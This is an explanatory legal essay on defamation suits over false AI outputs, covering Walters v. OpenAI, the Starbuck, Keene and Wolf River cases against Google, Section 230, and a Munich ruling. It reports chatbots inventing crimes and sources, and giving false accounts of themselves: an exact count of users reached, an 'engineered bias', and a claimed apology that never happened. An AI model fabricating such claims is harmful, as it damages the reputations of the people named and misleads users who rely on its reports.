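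Walters's programme, by his own account, reached 1.2 million people in each fifteen-minute segment, and Cason also held that he was a public figure, at least on gun rights. Walters therefore had to prove actual malice, and nothing suggested that anyone at OpenAI had known about the embezzlement story. Cason counted the company's warnings in its favour on this question too, as part of its effort to prevent errors and their effects.

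The third ground was damages. Walters testified that the output had not harmed him and that he was not seeking compensation for actual harm. He argued instead that courts can presume harm when somebody falsely accuses a person of a crime. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* explains that Cason held his testimony had rebutted that presumption. Punitive damages were unavailable because he had neither asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia requires, nor proved actual malice. Goldman thinks he should have dropped the case as soon as he admitted he had suffered no harm.

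### Can a reader who has been warned still read an accusation?

The developers' argument starts from the sound principle that what a statement means depends on how reasonable readers take it, which also protects insults and exaggeration. AEI compares OpenAI's argument to a libel claim by the preacher Jerry Falwell, who sued *Hustler* magazine over a parody advertisement in which he had sex with his mother in an outhouse. The jury rejected the claim because no reasonable reader would have taken the advertisement as fact. A developer can add that its model predicts words and may write something different next time. On this view, an answer is closer to a first guess that the user has agreed to check than to a report. Riehl and Walters could not reproduce the embezzlement story, which fits this description quite well.

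But *Hustler*'s readers knew that the whole advertisement was a joke, whereas people use ChatGPT because they know that much of what it writes is true. It had accurately summarised the same lawsuit for Riehl in his previous conversation. A general warning appears beside correct and incorrect answers alike, so it cannot help a reader decide which sentence to doubt. As with Dr Marrable's score, someone who asks only once cannot see that the output varies.

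Volokh replies to the developers that a statement can be defamatory even when readers know it may be wrong. Likewise, under existing law, calling a rumour unconfirmed doesn't automatically excuse a newspaper that prints it.

An accusation can also do harm without convincing anybody. Suppose a parent is choosing between two babysitters, and a chatbot answers that one of them has a conviction for hurting a child. Before asking, the parent thought the chance of this was close to zero. The warning may have reduced their confidence in the answer from 90% to 20%, but 20% is still more than enough reason to hire the other babysitter.

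This suggests that Cason's first ground combines two questions that courts could keep apart: whether readers understand the words as a factual accusation, and whether they believe it. If a notorious liar tells you that your accountant steals from clients, you understand the accusation even if you dismiss it. Riehl seems to have been in this position. His disbelief is a good reason to find that Walters suffered no loss, which was the third ground, but a weaker reason to find that the output did not accuse Walters.

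Chatbot warnings also go to the user rather than the person harmed by an error, who never accepted the terms of use and may never learn of the conversation. A label on a power saw protects the person who reads it and is careful, but a chatbot's warning protects the person harmed only if the user checks the answer. Riehl did check, but he had the real complaint and a professional reason to read it, and a parent or landlord usually has neither.

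Specific warnings deserve more weight than general ones. If a system's reply states that it cannot open a document, the user has a reason to distrust its summary of that document. But a user who tries again and receives a detailed summary could reasonably suppose that the problem has gone away. Volokh, a law professor who had studied these errors, first wrote about the case working from a complaint that did not mention the refusal, and he assumed that Riehl had used an add-on that let ChatGPT read PDF files.

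### Warnings before the evidence is in

Google relied on *Walters* in both Starbuck's and Keene's suits, and neither judge accepted the comparison. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the July ruling in Delaware, Judge Adams (2026) considered warnings twice, because Google argued both that they stopped any reasonable person from relying on the output and that they were inconsistent with actual malice. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a warning, so Google asked the court to take judicial notice of the wording, which means accepting it without ordinary proof. Adams refused because nothing in the record established which warning had appeared, how prominent it was, or whether the people who read the false claims about Starbuck had seen it.

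A fuller record could change that part of the ruling. Adams's treatment of belief is harder for Google to overcome, because it is a point of law. Google had relied on *Walters* to argue that the recipient must actually have believed the statement. Delaware law requires a plaintiff to show that a third party would understand the statement as defamatory, not that anyone believed it. The ruling therefore separates understanding from belief, which Cason had conflated. Adams also noted that two people had approached Starbuck about claims from Google's AI, and inferred that they had not simply dismissed what they read.

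On actual malice, Adams pointed out that Starbuck, unlike Walters, alleged deliberate falsehood and said that he had complained to Google beforehand. Google cited no case on how a warning affects such an allegation. It is hard to see why a general warning would help much once a company has learned of a particular false accusation, because "This may contain mistakes" describes a risk of errors that the company cannot identify.

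In a brief filed in Keene's case in January 2026, Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews convey facts, according to a summary by the legal news service Mealey's in *Google* (2026). Judge Durkin treated the presence of any disclaimer as a disputed question of fact, and in his September ruling he analysed the overviews as if there had been none.

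Some of Durkin's reasoning would still apply if Google proved that the warning was there. As Reason quotes the opinion, he contrasted a person who chooses to ask a chatbot for a piece of work, and sees repeated signs that it is false, with a person who types a name into a search engine and wants facts. Google itself said its search engine should "connect a user most efficiently to relevant and reliable information." Google also argued that users could easily have found the error by opening the linked Wikipedia article. Durkin thought many would have no reason to, because a citation suggests that somebody or something has already consulted the source.

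The citation and the warning conflict, because the citation implies that the sentence has support and the warning implies that it may not. Neither ruling had evidence about which of them readers notice, but a court will eventually need some, such as eye-tracking studies, surveys or Google's figures on how many people click through to the sources.

Both rulings are preliminary, and a plaintiff who wins an early ruling can still lose the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Lets First AI Libel Case Go Forward* reported in 2024 that Cason had refused to dismiss Walters's suit, but sixteen months later Walters lost on every ground. Google may yet prove that its warning appeared on every overview. That would not have been enough in Munich, where the court ruled against Google's overviews and did not accept a disclaimer as an excuse.

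### How far *Walters* reaches

A Georgia trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, but other judges may well adopt two of Cason's conclusions, which do not depend on Riehl's unusual knowledge. The first is that a developer is not negligent merely because it knows that its model makes mistakes. The second is that a plaintiff who claims the developer was careless needs evidence of what a careful developer would have done, probably from an expert.

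The finding that the output stated no facts depends much more on who was reading. If Riehl had been a recruiter looking up Walters for a job, he would have seen the same warning under the text box, but he would have had no press release, no copy of the real complaint and no friendship with the man to make him suspicious. Cason's opinion gives little guidance on whether the warning would have been enough on its own. Quinn Emanuel describe the decision as reassuring for developers, but on narrow grounds, and list users who do not know that chatbots invent things among the harder cases.

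The result might also have been different if Riehl had published the story. OpenAI's warnings appeared on its website and in its terms, so they would not have accompanied a paragraph he copied into an article. AmmoLand's readers would have seen an accusation of embezzlement under a journalist's name. Riehl would have been an obvious defendant. OpenAI could have argued that he had ignored its warnings, but it could hardly have argued that his readers had seen them.

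Some of the facts that helped OpenAI would also be missing in a case about a newer chatbot. Many chatbots can now search the web and open links, so a user who made Riehl's request today might receive a summary with a citation and no refusal. That would be much more like Keene's search than Riehl's conversation, so the distinction Durkin drew between chatbots and search engines may not last long.

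Writing for the British media-law blog Inforrm (2026) a year after the decision, the solicitor's associate Nataly Tedone argues that the finding about reasonable readers will become harder to sustain as people come to trust AI systems more. She thinks a claim like Walters's would probably fail in England because the Defamation Act 2013 requires serious harm to reputation, and a statement read by one person who does not believe it is unlikely to cause such harm. An English judge could therefore reach the same result as Cason without deciding how a warning affects a statement's meaning.

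Better models may further weaken the argument that a warning protects the developer. Users of a chatbot that is wrong about people one time in five soon learn to check its answers, but most will stop checking one that is wrong one time in a thousand, even if it carries the same warning. Anyone the more accurate chatbot falsely accuses will then face readers who have good reason to believe the accusation. Its developer would have a stronger defence against negligence, since it could show how much it had done to prevent errors, but a weaker argument that nobody would take the chatbot's answers as fact.

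## Who read it, what the company knew, and what harm followed

A plaintiff suing for defamation in the United States over an AI answer must prove publication, fault and harm, as well as a false factual accusation. A newspaper clearly has readers, and the court can question its reporter and editor about what they knew. But an AI company may have generated the accusation once, for one stranger, without any employee seeing it.

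### Finding a reader

Publication requires only one reader, but the plaintiff has to show that someone read the statement. American courts generally presume that somebody read an article in a newspaper with a normal circulation, but not a report prepared for a single customer. In *Fernandez v. RentGrow* (2024), a tenant-screening firm had wrongly flagged a man as a possible match for a name on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. A federal appeals court held that he lacked the concrete injury needed to sue, because there was no evidence that anyone at the landlord's office had read that part of the report.

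An AI Overview on a popular search is more like the newspaper, since many people probably see similar text. A chatbot's reply is more like the tenant report, because usually only the user and the company have a copy. Publication is much easier to prove if somebody reprints the text. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning brought a case in Ireland against Microsoft and an Indian news outlet over an article that falsely said he was facing trial for sexual misconduct. The outlet had used a chatbot to produce the article, which appeared with his photograph on Microsoft's MSN portal.

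Plaintiffs often find these errors by looking themselves up. If a woman asks a chatbot about herself and is the only person who reads its false accusation, the accusation has not been published in the legal sense. Asking a friend to run the same search may not help, because many American courts hold that plaintiffs consent to a publication their own side requested. In 1849, however, an English court let the Duke of Brunswick sue after his servant, on his orders, bought a seventeen-year-old back issue of a newspaper.

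A more radical defence is that a chatbot's reply to its user is never publication. According to the media lawyer Lambert in *Defamation in the AI Age*, OpenAI made this argument in *Walters*. The judge's stated reasons did not address it, so it remains untested. Google did not press the broader point against Robby Starbuck, since it assumed, for its motion only, that an AI output can be defamatory. Adams expressly took no position on that assumption.

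### Starbuck's 22 outputs

Starbuck's dispute with Google began in December 2023, when he learned that Bard, the company's first public chatbot, had linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. According to his complaint, Bard cited articles, videos and books that did not exist as support. He posted about it on X, tagging Google, its chief executive and its chief scientist. Carla Sonnenberg, a Google employee who knew two of the engineers, asked him the same day to email her the details. In February 2024 he posted again, and two days later she wrote that she had tried to help and had just resigned.

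Google's legal department received written complaints from Starbuck on July 31 and August 12, 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over all came later, between August 14 and October 17, with five on August 14. Most are invented accusations of sexual or violent misconduct, and four say that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The last says that he pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. The 22 do not include the statements about Spencer. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes those as part of what Google could have to pay for, but Adams treated them only as background that might show what Google knew.

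Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 statements. In a court filing quoted by Reuters, it wrote that the suit "fails to name a single person who was actually misled". Google also accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to produce the statements, which his lawyer called "victim blaming" (Brittain, 2025). If Starbuck or his team wrote the prompts, they may have been the only readers. His complaint attributes one group of answers, from August 15, to a third party's queries, but does not identify that person.

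Starbuck had three kinds of evidence that other people had read false statements about him. He alleged that the 22 statements had reached third parties, including his children and colleagues. Two unnamed people had approached him in 2025, one to ask about assault allegations and the other believing he had been at the Capitol. One of Google's AI tools had also generated a statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users.

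Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the system on this one point while arguing that it constantly made things up about him. Adams replied that rejecting the figure would mean drawing an inference in Google's favour, which a judge can't do on a motion to dismiss. It was at least possible that the system tracked its users and had counted correctly. If so, she could infer that some of those users had received some of the 22 statements.

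The number is almost useless as evidence. A chatbot normally has no access to a count of other people's conversations, and a total that is exact to the last digit is typical of what a model produces when a question calls for a number. Many of the listed statements also came from Gemma, which Google offers mainly to software developers, so it probably had a far smaller audience than the Gemini app. The complaint gives another reason for doubt. When Starbuck asked Bard in 2023 whether it had lied about him, Bard replied that Google had acknowledged the error and apologised, but Starbuck says Google had done neither.

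If Google has kept its records, they could replace this figure with a real one. Starbuck will also have to produce the two people who approached him. His lawyer accepted at the hearing that somebody would have to name and question them later in the case, and that this was "probably our problem". Adams agreed that proving publication might be difficult.

### Whose state of mind counts

A public figure suing a company for defamation must prove actual malice by showing what particular people there knew. The rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the newspaper had run an advertisement containing errors about the police in Montgomery, Alabama. Stories in the paper's own files would have exposed some of the errors, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because nobody had shown that the staff responsible for the advertisement knew what was in the files. A court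 therefore can't combine facts known to different employees and treat them as the company's knowledge.

This suits newspapers, where someone decides to print each item. Nobody at Google decided to write that Starbuck had shot a man. Starbuck therefore has to find an earlier human decision, either to build the system so that it would produce such claims or to leave it running after learning that it did.

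He pleaded both. For the first, he again relied on the system's output about itself, this time that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people Google's executives disagree with politically. Google said that he had used manipulative prompts to get this output. Adams called the theory "sensational" but refused to disregard it before the parties had gathered evidence. She thought it possible that the system could examine its own design and report on it accurately, in which case Google would have acted deliberately.

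A language model's account of why its developer made particular choices is weak evidence, because training does not teach it those reasons. A model may agree with a user who repeatedly suggests political bias, and the web contains many accusations of such bias against Google. In October 2025, Google responded generally that an independent study had found its models the least biased, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. Google did not name the study, and models with low average bias could still be biased against one man.

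Starbuck's complaint contains one observation that other people could test. Bard had written arguments for executing Starbuck, but it refused when a user asked for an argument that "AOC", the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, should be put to death. A single pair of prompts can't distinguish political animus from a safety filter that recognised only one of the names. Hundreds of pairs, naming people matched for fame and run many times, could show whether there was a pattern. Even then, Starbuck would need internal documents or testimony to show that somebody had intended it.

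The second route, through Starbuck's complaints to Google, is more promising. Adams had not seen the two letters and did not know which statements they identified. She held that they could have described the same 22 falsehoods and reached the people who police the system's output, and that those people could then have done nothing. Google said the letters had gone to lawyers instead of engineers, but she was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for AI output, since running these tools is a team effort. Starbuck did not have to explain at this stage how Google could have fixed the problem.

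The letters will have to be quite specific to prove actual malice. Someone who knows that a system has falsely linked Starbuck to Spencer does not know from that alone that it will invent a shooting. But someone who knows that it has repeatedly invented crimes about him has good reason to expect more, and a jury might call it reckless to let the system keep answering questions about him. In *Walters*, the court rejected the argument that knowing a model makes mistakes is enough, but Starbuck's claim, if the letters support it, is that Google knew about mistakes concerning him in particular.

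Adams also relied on the allegation that Google's AI had fabricated its sources, because courts have treated fabrication as evidence of actual malice. That inference is weaker for software. A reporter who invents a *Rolling Stone* article knows that it doesn't exist, but a model's reference to an invented article does not show that any employee knew it was invented.

### Why the Delaware ruling proves little

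Starbuck's suit survived largely because he filed it in Delaware. He could sue there because Google is a Delaware company, and, like Newsom, he had to show only that success was possible. Delaware judges also accept vague allegations as long as they give the defendant notice of the claim. Federal courts require more, because the claim must be plausible. Google argued that judges should dismiss weak defamation suits early to protect free speech, but Adams knew of no Delaware decision that definitively set a higher standard for such suits.

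Google also argued that Starbuck had to plead actual malice with clear and convincing evidence. He must meet that standard at trial, and it is much more demanding than the ordinary balance of probabilities. The AI's descriptions of its audience and its motives were enough to start the exchange of evidence, but they are unlikely to be enough at the next stage without support from Google's logs, the letters or the people who received the statements.

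### Keene's repeated complaints

James Keene has better evidence of what Google knew, because he complained three times in 2025 and Google allegedly apologized. According to Reason, Judge Durkin ruled on September 14, 2026 that he could continue his case over three of the four overviews, but not over the one that said only that he had been convicted of drug trafficking, presumably because he pleaded guilty in 1997. His case is in federal court, so it met the higher pleading standard.

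Publication was also easier for him to prove, because he could point to relatives and friends who had seen two of the overviews. But they are not ideal witnesses on harm, because they knew him and so were the people least likely to believe that he was in prison for life. A film producer who searched for his name while considering him for work, and then never called, would be much better evidence, but Keene would have no way of knowing about it.

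As Bot Mutiny reports, Keene counts as a limited public figure and must therefore prove actual malice. In his amended complaint of October 14, 2026, he tries to do this by showing that the errors continued. Besides the June 2026 overview that again said he was in prison for life, the complaint quotes one from July that called him a "successful drug/gun dealer". Others from late September described him as a "former drug-dealing kingpin" and reported a ten-year sentence for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene says that he never sold guns and was never charged with a weapons offence.

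The June statement is his best evidence because it repeats, almost word for word, a claim from the previous summer. Anyone at Google who had read his complaints and could have stopped the statement would have known it was false. When newspaper editors discover an error after printing, the error is little evidence of what they knew when they printed it. But an AI system writes its answer again for each search, so an overview generated in June 2026 is arguably a new publication by a company that had known the truth for a year.

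The other 2026 statements are weaker. Keene had told Google that he was not serving a life sentence, but he had not told it that he had never sold guns. Calling a former drug dealer a "kingpin" is also partly a matter of judgement, though the word implies a scale of dealing that evidence could refute.

He also has to connect the apologies to people who controlled the overviews. An apology proves that somebody at Google received the complaint, but it may have been a support worker with no such control. If companies can have one group read complaints and another change the system, then argue that neither had both the knowledge and the responsibility, the rule from *Sullivan* would reward them for passing on as little as possible. But recklessness includes deliberately avoiding the truth, so a plaintiff could argue that managers arranged not to learn of particular complaints. He would need evidence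 that they did so on purpose.

Bot Mutiny found that the amended complaint seeks at least $2.5 million on its first page but "$250.000.000", apparently $250 million, in a later paragraph. The complaint alleges libel per se, the category of accusation from which courts may presume harm.

### A company that was not famous

Unlike these plaintiffs, Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, lost customers who had read the false claim. In September 2024 its staff found Google reporting that the state's attorney general had sued the company for deceptive sales practices. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River Electric's complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), reproduces several versions of the claim. One dated the lawsuit to 2022 and another to March 2024. A third mentioned court judgments that had returned over $300,000 to consumers.

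The attorney general did sue solar companies and lenders in April 2022. Google's overviews cited his announcement, which lists ten parties, and a radio station's news article about the case. Neither mentions Wolf River. The overviews also cited customer reviews of Wolf River and a newspaper article about hidden fees, and the model apparently merged these sources into one story. Google's search box then suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name.

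A private person generally has to prove only negligence, which does not require anyone to have known that the statement was false. Wolf River's case is considerably stronger than earlier ones, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), because Wolf River does not appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. Under the negligence standard, it need not show what a particular engineer knew.

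But Wolf River still has to identify what care was missing, which Walters never did. Its complaint suggests an obvious precaution, which is for software to check that the cited announcement names a company before stating that the attorney general sued it. The check would be easy to run but imperfect, because a company may trade under several names and a page can mention a business without accusing it of anything. An expert would have to show how many false accusations the check would catch and how many accurate answers it would block.

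Wolf River's own account of Google's response may also help. PPC Land quotes Google as saying that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had "acted quickly to fix it". But on November 11, 2025, eight months after Wolf River sued, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the false claim of a lawsuit. That result is evidence of how well Google fixed a specific, known error, which is a narrower question than whether it was careless to launch AI Overviews at all.

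Minnesota law may make the case harder for the plaintiff to win. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), the state's supreme court held that a private individual had to prove only negligence, but that a corporation suing a media defendant had to prove actual malice if the statement concerned a matter of legitimate public interest in the area. Alleged fraud by the state's solar installers could well qualify. To benefit from this rule, Google would have to persuade the court that it is a media defendant, though technology companies have not always wanted to be described that way.

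Reason notes that four Wolf River officers are also plaintiffs, because overviews apparently mentioned them by name. As individuals, they could rely on the negligence rule even if the company could not. However, they would have to prove harm to their own reputations, and most of the documented losses are the company's.

Google tried to move the case to federal court but missed the deadline. It had thirty days from when it could tell the claim was worth more than $75,000. It received the lawsuit and a letter claiming $24.7 million in losses on March 14, 2025, but did not file until June 9. On January 9, 2026, Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent the case back to Minnesota state court. The Volokh Conspiracy explains that large corporate defendants are thought to prefer federal court, partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases.

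### Putting a price on a false answer

Wolf River has unusually concrete evidence of loss. According to PPC Land, a customer cancelled a $39,680 contract on March 3, 2025 after searching for the company on Google. Two days later another cancelled a $150,000 contract, although the chief executive had assured him the claims were false. On March 11 a non-profit withdrew from projects worth $174,044, citing lawsuits involving the attorney general's office. The company says competitors raised the supposed lawsuit in sales meetings, and that some customers followed the overviews' advice to complain to the attorney general.

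The company has cited about $388,000 in cancelled contracts but estimates its total damages at $110 million to $210 million, more than 280 times as much. Some of the difference may be real losses that it cannot document, since people who decide not to call a contractor never explain why. But the company will need an economist to separate the effect of Google's false claims from changes in the solar market and from genuine customer reviews, which the overviews also cited. Courts also normally compensate lost profit rather than lost sales, because a contractor who loses a $150,000 job does not have to buy the panels.

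Many plaintiffs will be unable to show a specific loss, such as a cancelled contract, and they can rely less than they once could on the traditional presumption of harm. Since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), if the statement involved a matter of public concern, a plaintiff who proves only negligence must also prove actual injury. Presumed and punitive damages in such cases require proof of actual malice.

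The exception for private matters could be important for chatbots. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit-reporting company sent five subscribers a false report that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A seventeen-year-old student working for the credit company had confused the contractor with a former employee who had filed. The jury awarded $50,000 in presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages. The Supreme Court let the award stand without proof of actual malice, because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. A chatbot that falsely tells one landlord that a prospective tenant is bankrupt makes much the same mistake, to an even smaller audience. Wolf River is less likely to benefit from the exception, since a state lawsuit over consumer fraud sounds like a public matter.

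States also differ on whether to presume damages. Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, does not presume them at all, and Google argued that Tennessee law applied and that he had not pleaded any real injury. Adams found that she did not need to choose between Tennessee and Delaware law, because Tennessee accepts emotional distress as an injury and Starbuck had described his fear that somebody who believed the accusations would attack him or his family. He mentioned the arrest of a person who had threatened to kill him and the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another political commentator. He will still have to show that Google's statements caused the distress, since a prominent activist might receive threats anyway.

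In England the main obstacle to a claim is section 1 of the Defamation Act 2013, which requires that the statement has caused or is likely to cause serious harm. A business that trades for profit must show serious financial loss. In *Lachaux v Independent Print* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held that judges must look at a statement's actual effect as well as the meaning of its words. They can infer serious harm from how many people read the statement, whether any of them knew the claimant or might come to know him, and how serious the accusation was.

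The accusation that Keene committed three murders is so grave that it would probably pass this test if enough people in England had seen it. He would then be in a much better position than in Illinois, because an English claimant does not have to prove fault and the publisher has to prove that the statement was true. Wolf River could rely on its cancelled contracts, but a small firm that suspected it had lost business and could not find the customers might fail in England before the court considered whether the AI company had been careless.

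### Settlements, and no awards

No American court appears to have awarded damages for a false statement that an AI system wrote about a person. Walters lost, Battle's case went to arbitration, and the suits against Google by Starbuck, Keene and Wolf River have not reached trial.

In his other suit, Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI had generated false statements that he took part in the Capitol riot and had ties to the QAnon conspiracy theory. They settled in August, and Meta took him on as an adviser on its AI. No judge ruled on whether Meta was at fault or what harm the statements had done him, so other plaintiffs can point to the settlement in negotiations but cannot cite it as legal authority. Starbuck sued Google two months after the settlement.

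Nina Brown, a professor of media law at Syracuse University, expects companies to settle when they are vulnerable, because a verdict against one could lead to many more claims. PPC Land reports that she expects few of these cases to reach trial. If she is right, the published rulings will come disproportionately from cases that a company thought it could win, such as *Walters*, and will make the law look more favourable to developers than the private settlements would.

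## Whose statement an AI answer is

Before a court considers publication, fault or harm, an AI company can argue that the words belong to the websites its system summarised. That argument works well for an ordinary list of search results. AI summaries are a harder case because they fall between carrying other people's words and making a statement of one's own, which the law treats very differently.

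### Carriers and authors

Under American common law, as under English law, someone who repeats a false accusation generally cannot defend themselves by naming its source, so a newspaper that prints a neighbour's false claim of theft can be liable even if it names the neighbour. Bookshops and libraries are liable only if they knew or should have known about the libel, because they cannot read everything they stock.

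In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of its users' messages, partly because Prodigy screened some of them for offensive language. A service that screened nothing would have been safer from liability. Congress disliked that result and in 1996 passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that came from another "information content provider". A review site that leaves up a false review after the victim complains is still immune, so the victim has to sue the reviewer.

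Section 230 does not protect a service for information it provides itself. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, quotes the definition of a provider, which covers anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A newspaper's website is therefore immune for readers' comments below an article but not for the article.

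An AI summary resembles both. The company's software composes the sentences, which appear on no other site. But when the system works as intended, the facts come from pages other people wrote.

### The information and the wording

The argument against immunity is that Google's software must be the source of the statement that James Keene was serving a life sentence, because neither Wikipedia's editors nor the person who searched for his name wrote it. In 2023, when the U.S. Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about video recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that an AI system that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting content, and so falls outside Section 230. The court decided the case on other grounds.

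Gorsuch took those verbs from the statute, and the best argument for the other side also relies on them. The services Section 230 covers include software that can "digest", "reorganize" or "translate" content, and to digest a text is to summarise it. The statute also protects a service from liability for somebody else's *information*, which is not the same as their wording. If a newspaper falsely reports that a teacher stole school funds, and an AI Overview accurately paraphrases the report, Google chose the words, but the false information came from the newspaper.

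Older cases about search engines give this argument some support. Colin O'Kroley searched for his own name and found a Google result in which the words "indecency with a child" appeared just before his name. The result came from a list of Texas court cases, and it had joined the end of one entry to the start of the next, O'Kroley's unrelated case. In 2016 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google because it had only shortened and displayed someone else's text. Three years later another appeals court held that Section 230 protected search engines that had turned addresses supplied by fraudulent locksmiths into pins on a map. The pins were new images, but they conveyed only what the locksmiths had claimed.

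*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008) limits this argument. In that case, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The court explained that an editor who trims a user's message for length keeps the immunity, but one who deletes the "not" from a message saying that a named person did not steal a painting is responsible for the libel.

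This suggests a workable test for AI summaries based on where the falsehood came from. Google has a respectable claim to immunity over the teacher, because its summary added nothing false, but a weak one over Keene. Sergii Grybniak's complaints against Google and X resemble the example of the deleted "not", since he says their systems turned a regulator's allegation into a court's finding. Jeffery Battle's case is very close to O'Kroley's, because both men appeared beside somebody else's crime. But O'Kroley's search result only placed two texts side by side, while Bing joined accounts of Battle and another man with a "However" that no source contained.

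Under the test, most victims also have somebody to sue. The teacher, for example, can sue the newspaper. Keene has no claim against Wikipedia, which reported his story accurately, so if Google were immune, nobody would be responsible for the false sentence.

No American court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 is a defence to defamation claims over chatbot answers or AI summaries. OpenAI defeated Mark Walters's claim on three other grounds, and according to Adams, Google's motion to dismiss Robby Starbuck's case challenged the elements of defamation.

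### A ruling about advertisements

The closest American decision, *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, concerns fraud. Investors lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for investment groups. One advertisement appeared to show Kevin O'Leary, a businessman from the television programme *Shark Tank*. The swindlers had placed the advertisements, so Meta claimed immunity for other people's content. The investors replied that Meta's advertising tools had helped to make the advertisements. One tool, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to write new text and alter images.

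Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in northern California, rejected Meta's defence on March 24, 2026. He relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who had asked the tool for an advertisement about making 10% a week. Some results repeated the journalist's phrase, but others promised "steady weekly income with our proven system", which the journalist had not written. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced this language without a prompt from a swindler, but he held that it could still be Meta's creation.

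Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, which concerned the same kind of fraud, on the same day. The swindlers had used the plaintiffs' likenesses in the advertisements to fake endorsements, and the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had shown the advertisements to more people. Seeborg held that Section 230 protects a company that distributes content that the swindlers alone devised. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests reading *Bouck* to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies word for word from a user or an indexed page, but not new material from the model. This reading would deny immunity to almost every AI summary. Seeborg's reasoning is a little narrower, because it depends on whether Meta added some of the false statements. A paraphrase that adds nothing false could be immune under his reasoning but not under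 Goldman's reading.

*Bouck* built on *Forrest v. Meta*, where another judge in the same court had allowed a similar claim in 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk*, the *Forrest* complaint described tools that mixed advertisers' images and text and used AI to optimise the result. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, think Seeborg went further than he needed to in *Bouck*, because he could have said only that Meta contributed materially to the advertisements. They call his conclusion that the text might be Meta's own creation "unprecedented".

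Seeborg applied similar logic to what Meta knew. Meta argued that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements, so nobody there had noticed the fraud. Seeborg called this argument "confounding", because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman objects that the judge never explained when a machine can be said to know something. If other courts followed Seeborg, a plaintiff like Starbuck might argue that whatever Google's systems had processed about him counted as Google's knowledge. *New York Times v. Sullivan* is a serious obstacle to that argument, because its test depends on the state of mind of particular employees.

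Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* on June 11, under a federal statute that bars certain state-law class actions over false statements in securities trading. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that the false statements were partly Meta's, and that argument brought their claims within the securities statute. A second judge dismissed two similar cases for the same reason in July. The securities statute would not bar a libel claim, but the March ruling is a trial judge's reading of a complaint, and other courts need not follow it.

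Higher courts may take a long time to settle the question. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, in *California v. Meta*, that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's denial of Section 230 immunity. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), a post on the Deeplinks blog of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the ruling misguided and warns that services will face long and costly suits over their users' speech. In AI cases, a company that loses on immunity will often have to hand over its records before it can appeal, which gives it another reason to settle.

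Congress could decide the matter sooner. In 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to remove Section 230 immunity from claims involving generative AI, but it never became law. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Such a law would settle the question only if it dealt with Section 230 directly, because a new right to sue does not necessarily remove an existing immunity. The draft's prospects are also poor. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

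### The Munich judgment

On May 28, 2026, the Munich Regional Court held in case 26 O 869/26 that two of Google's AI Overviews were Google's own statements, and that Google was directly responsible for them. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) calls the falsehood in the overviews "ordinary enough" and the theory of liability the unusual part.

The claimants were a Munich publishing group, which runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes mainly books and magazines about technology and history. On January 20, 2026, someone searched for the shop's name with *Betrugsmasche*, the German word for a scam, which Google's search box had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid and frequent changes of name. It then advised readers not to pay unjustified demands and to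 object to debt collectors by registered post. A search six days later produced a different text, which also began with "Yes" and described bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that customers could not remember.

Part of the confusion with other companies came from a law firm's warning about another business, which both overviews cited although it did not mention the publishers. The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on February 10 still produced much the same accusations, and two weeks later Google asked for more information.

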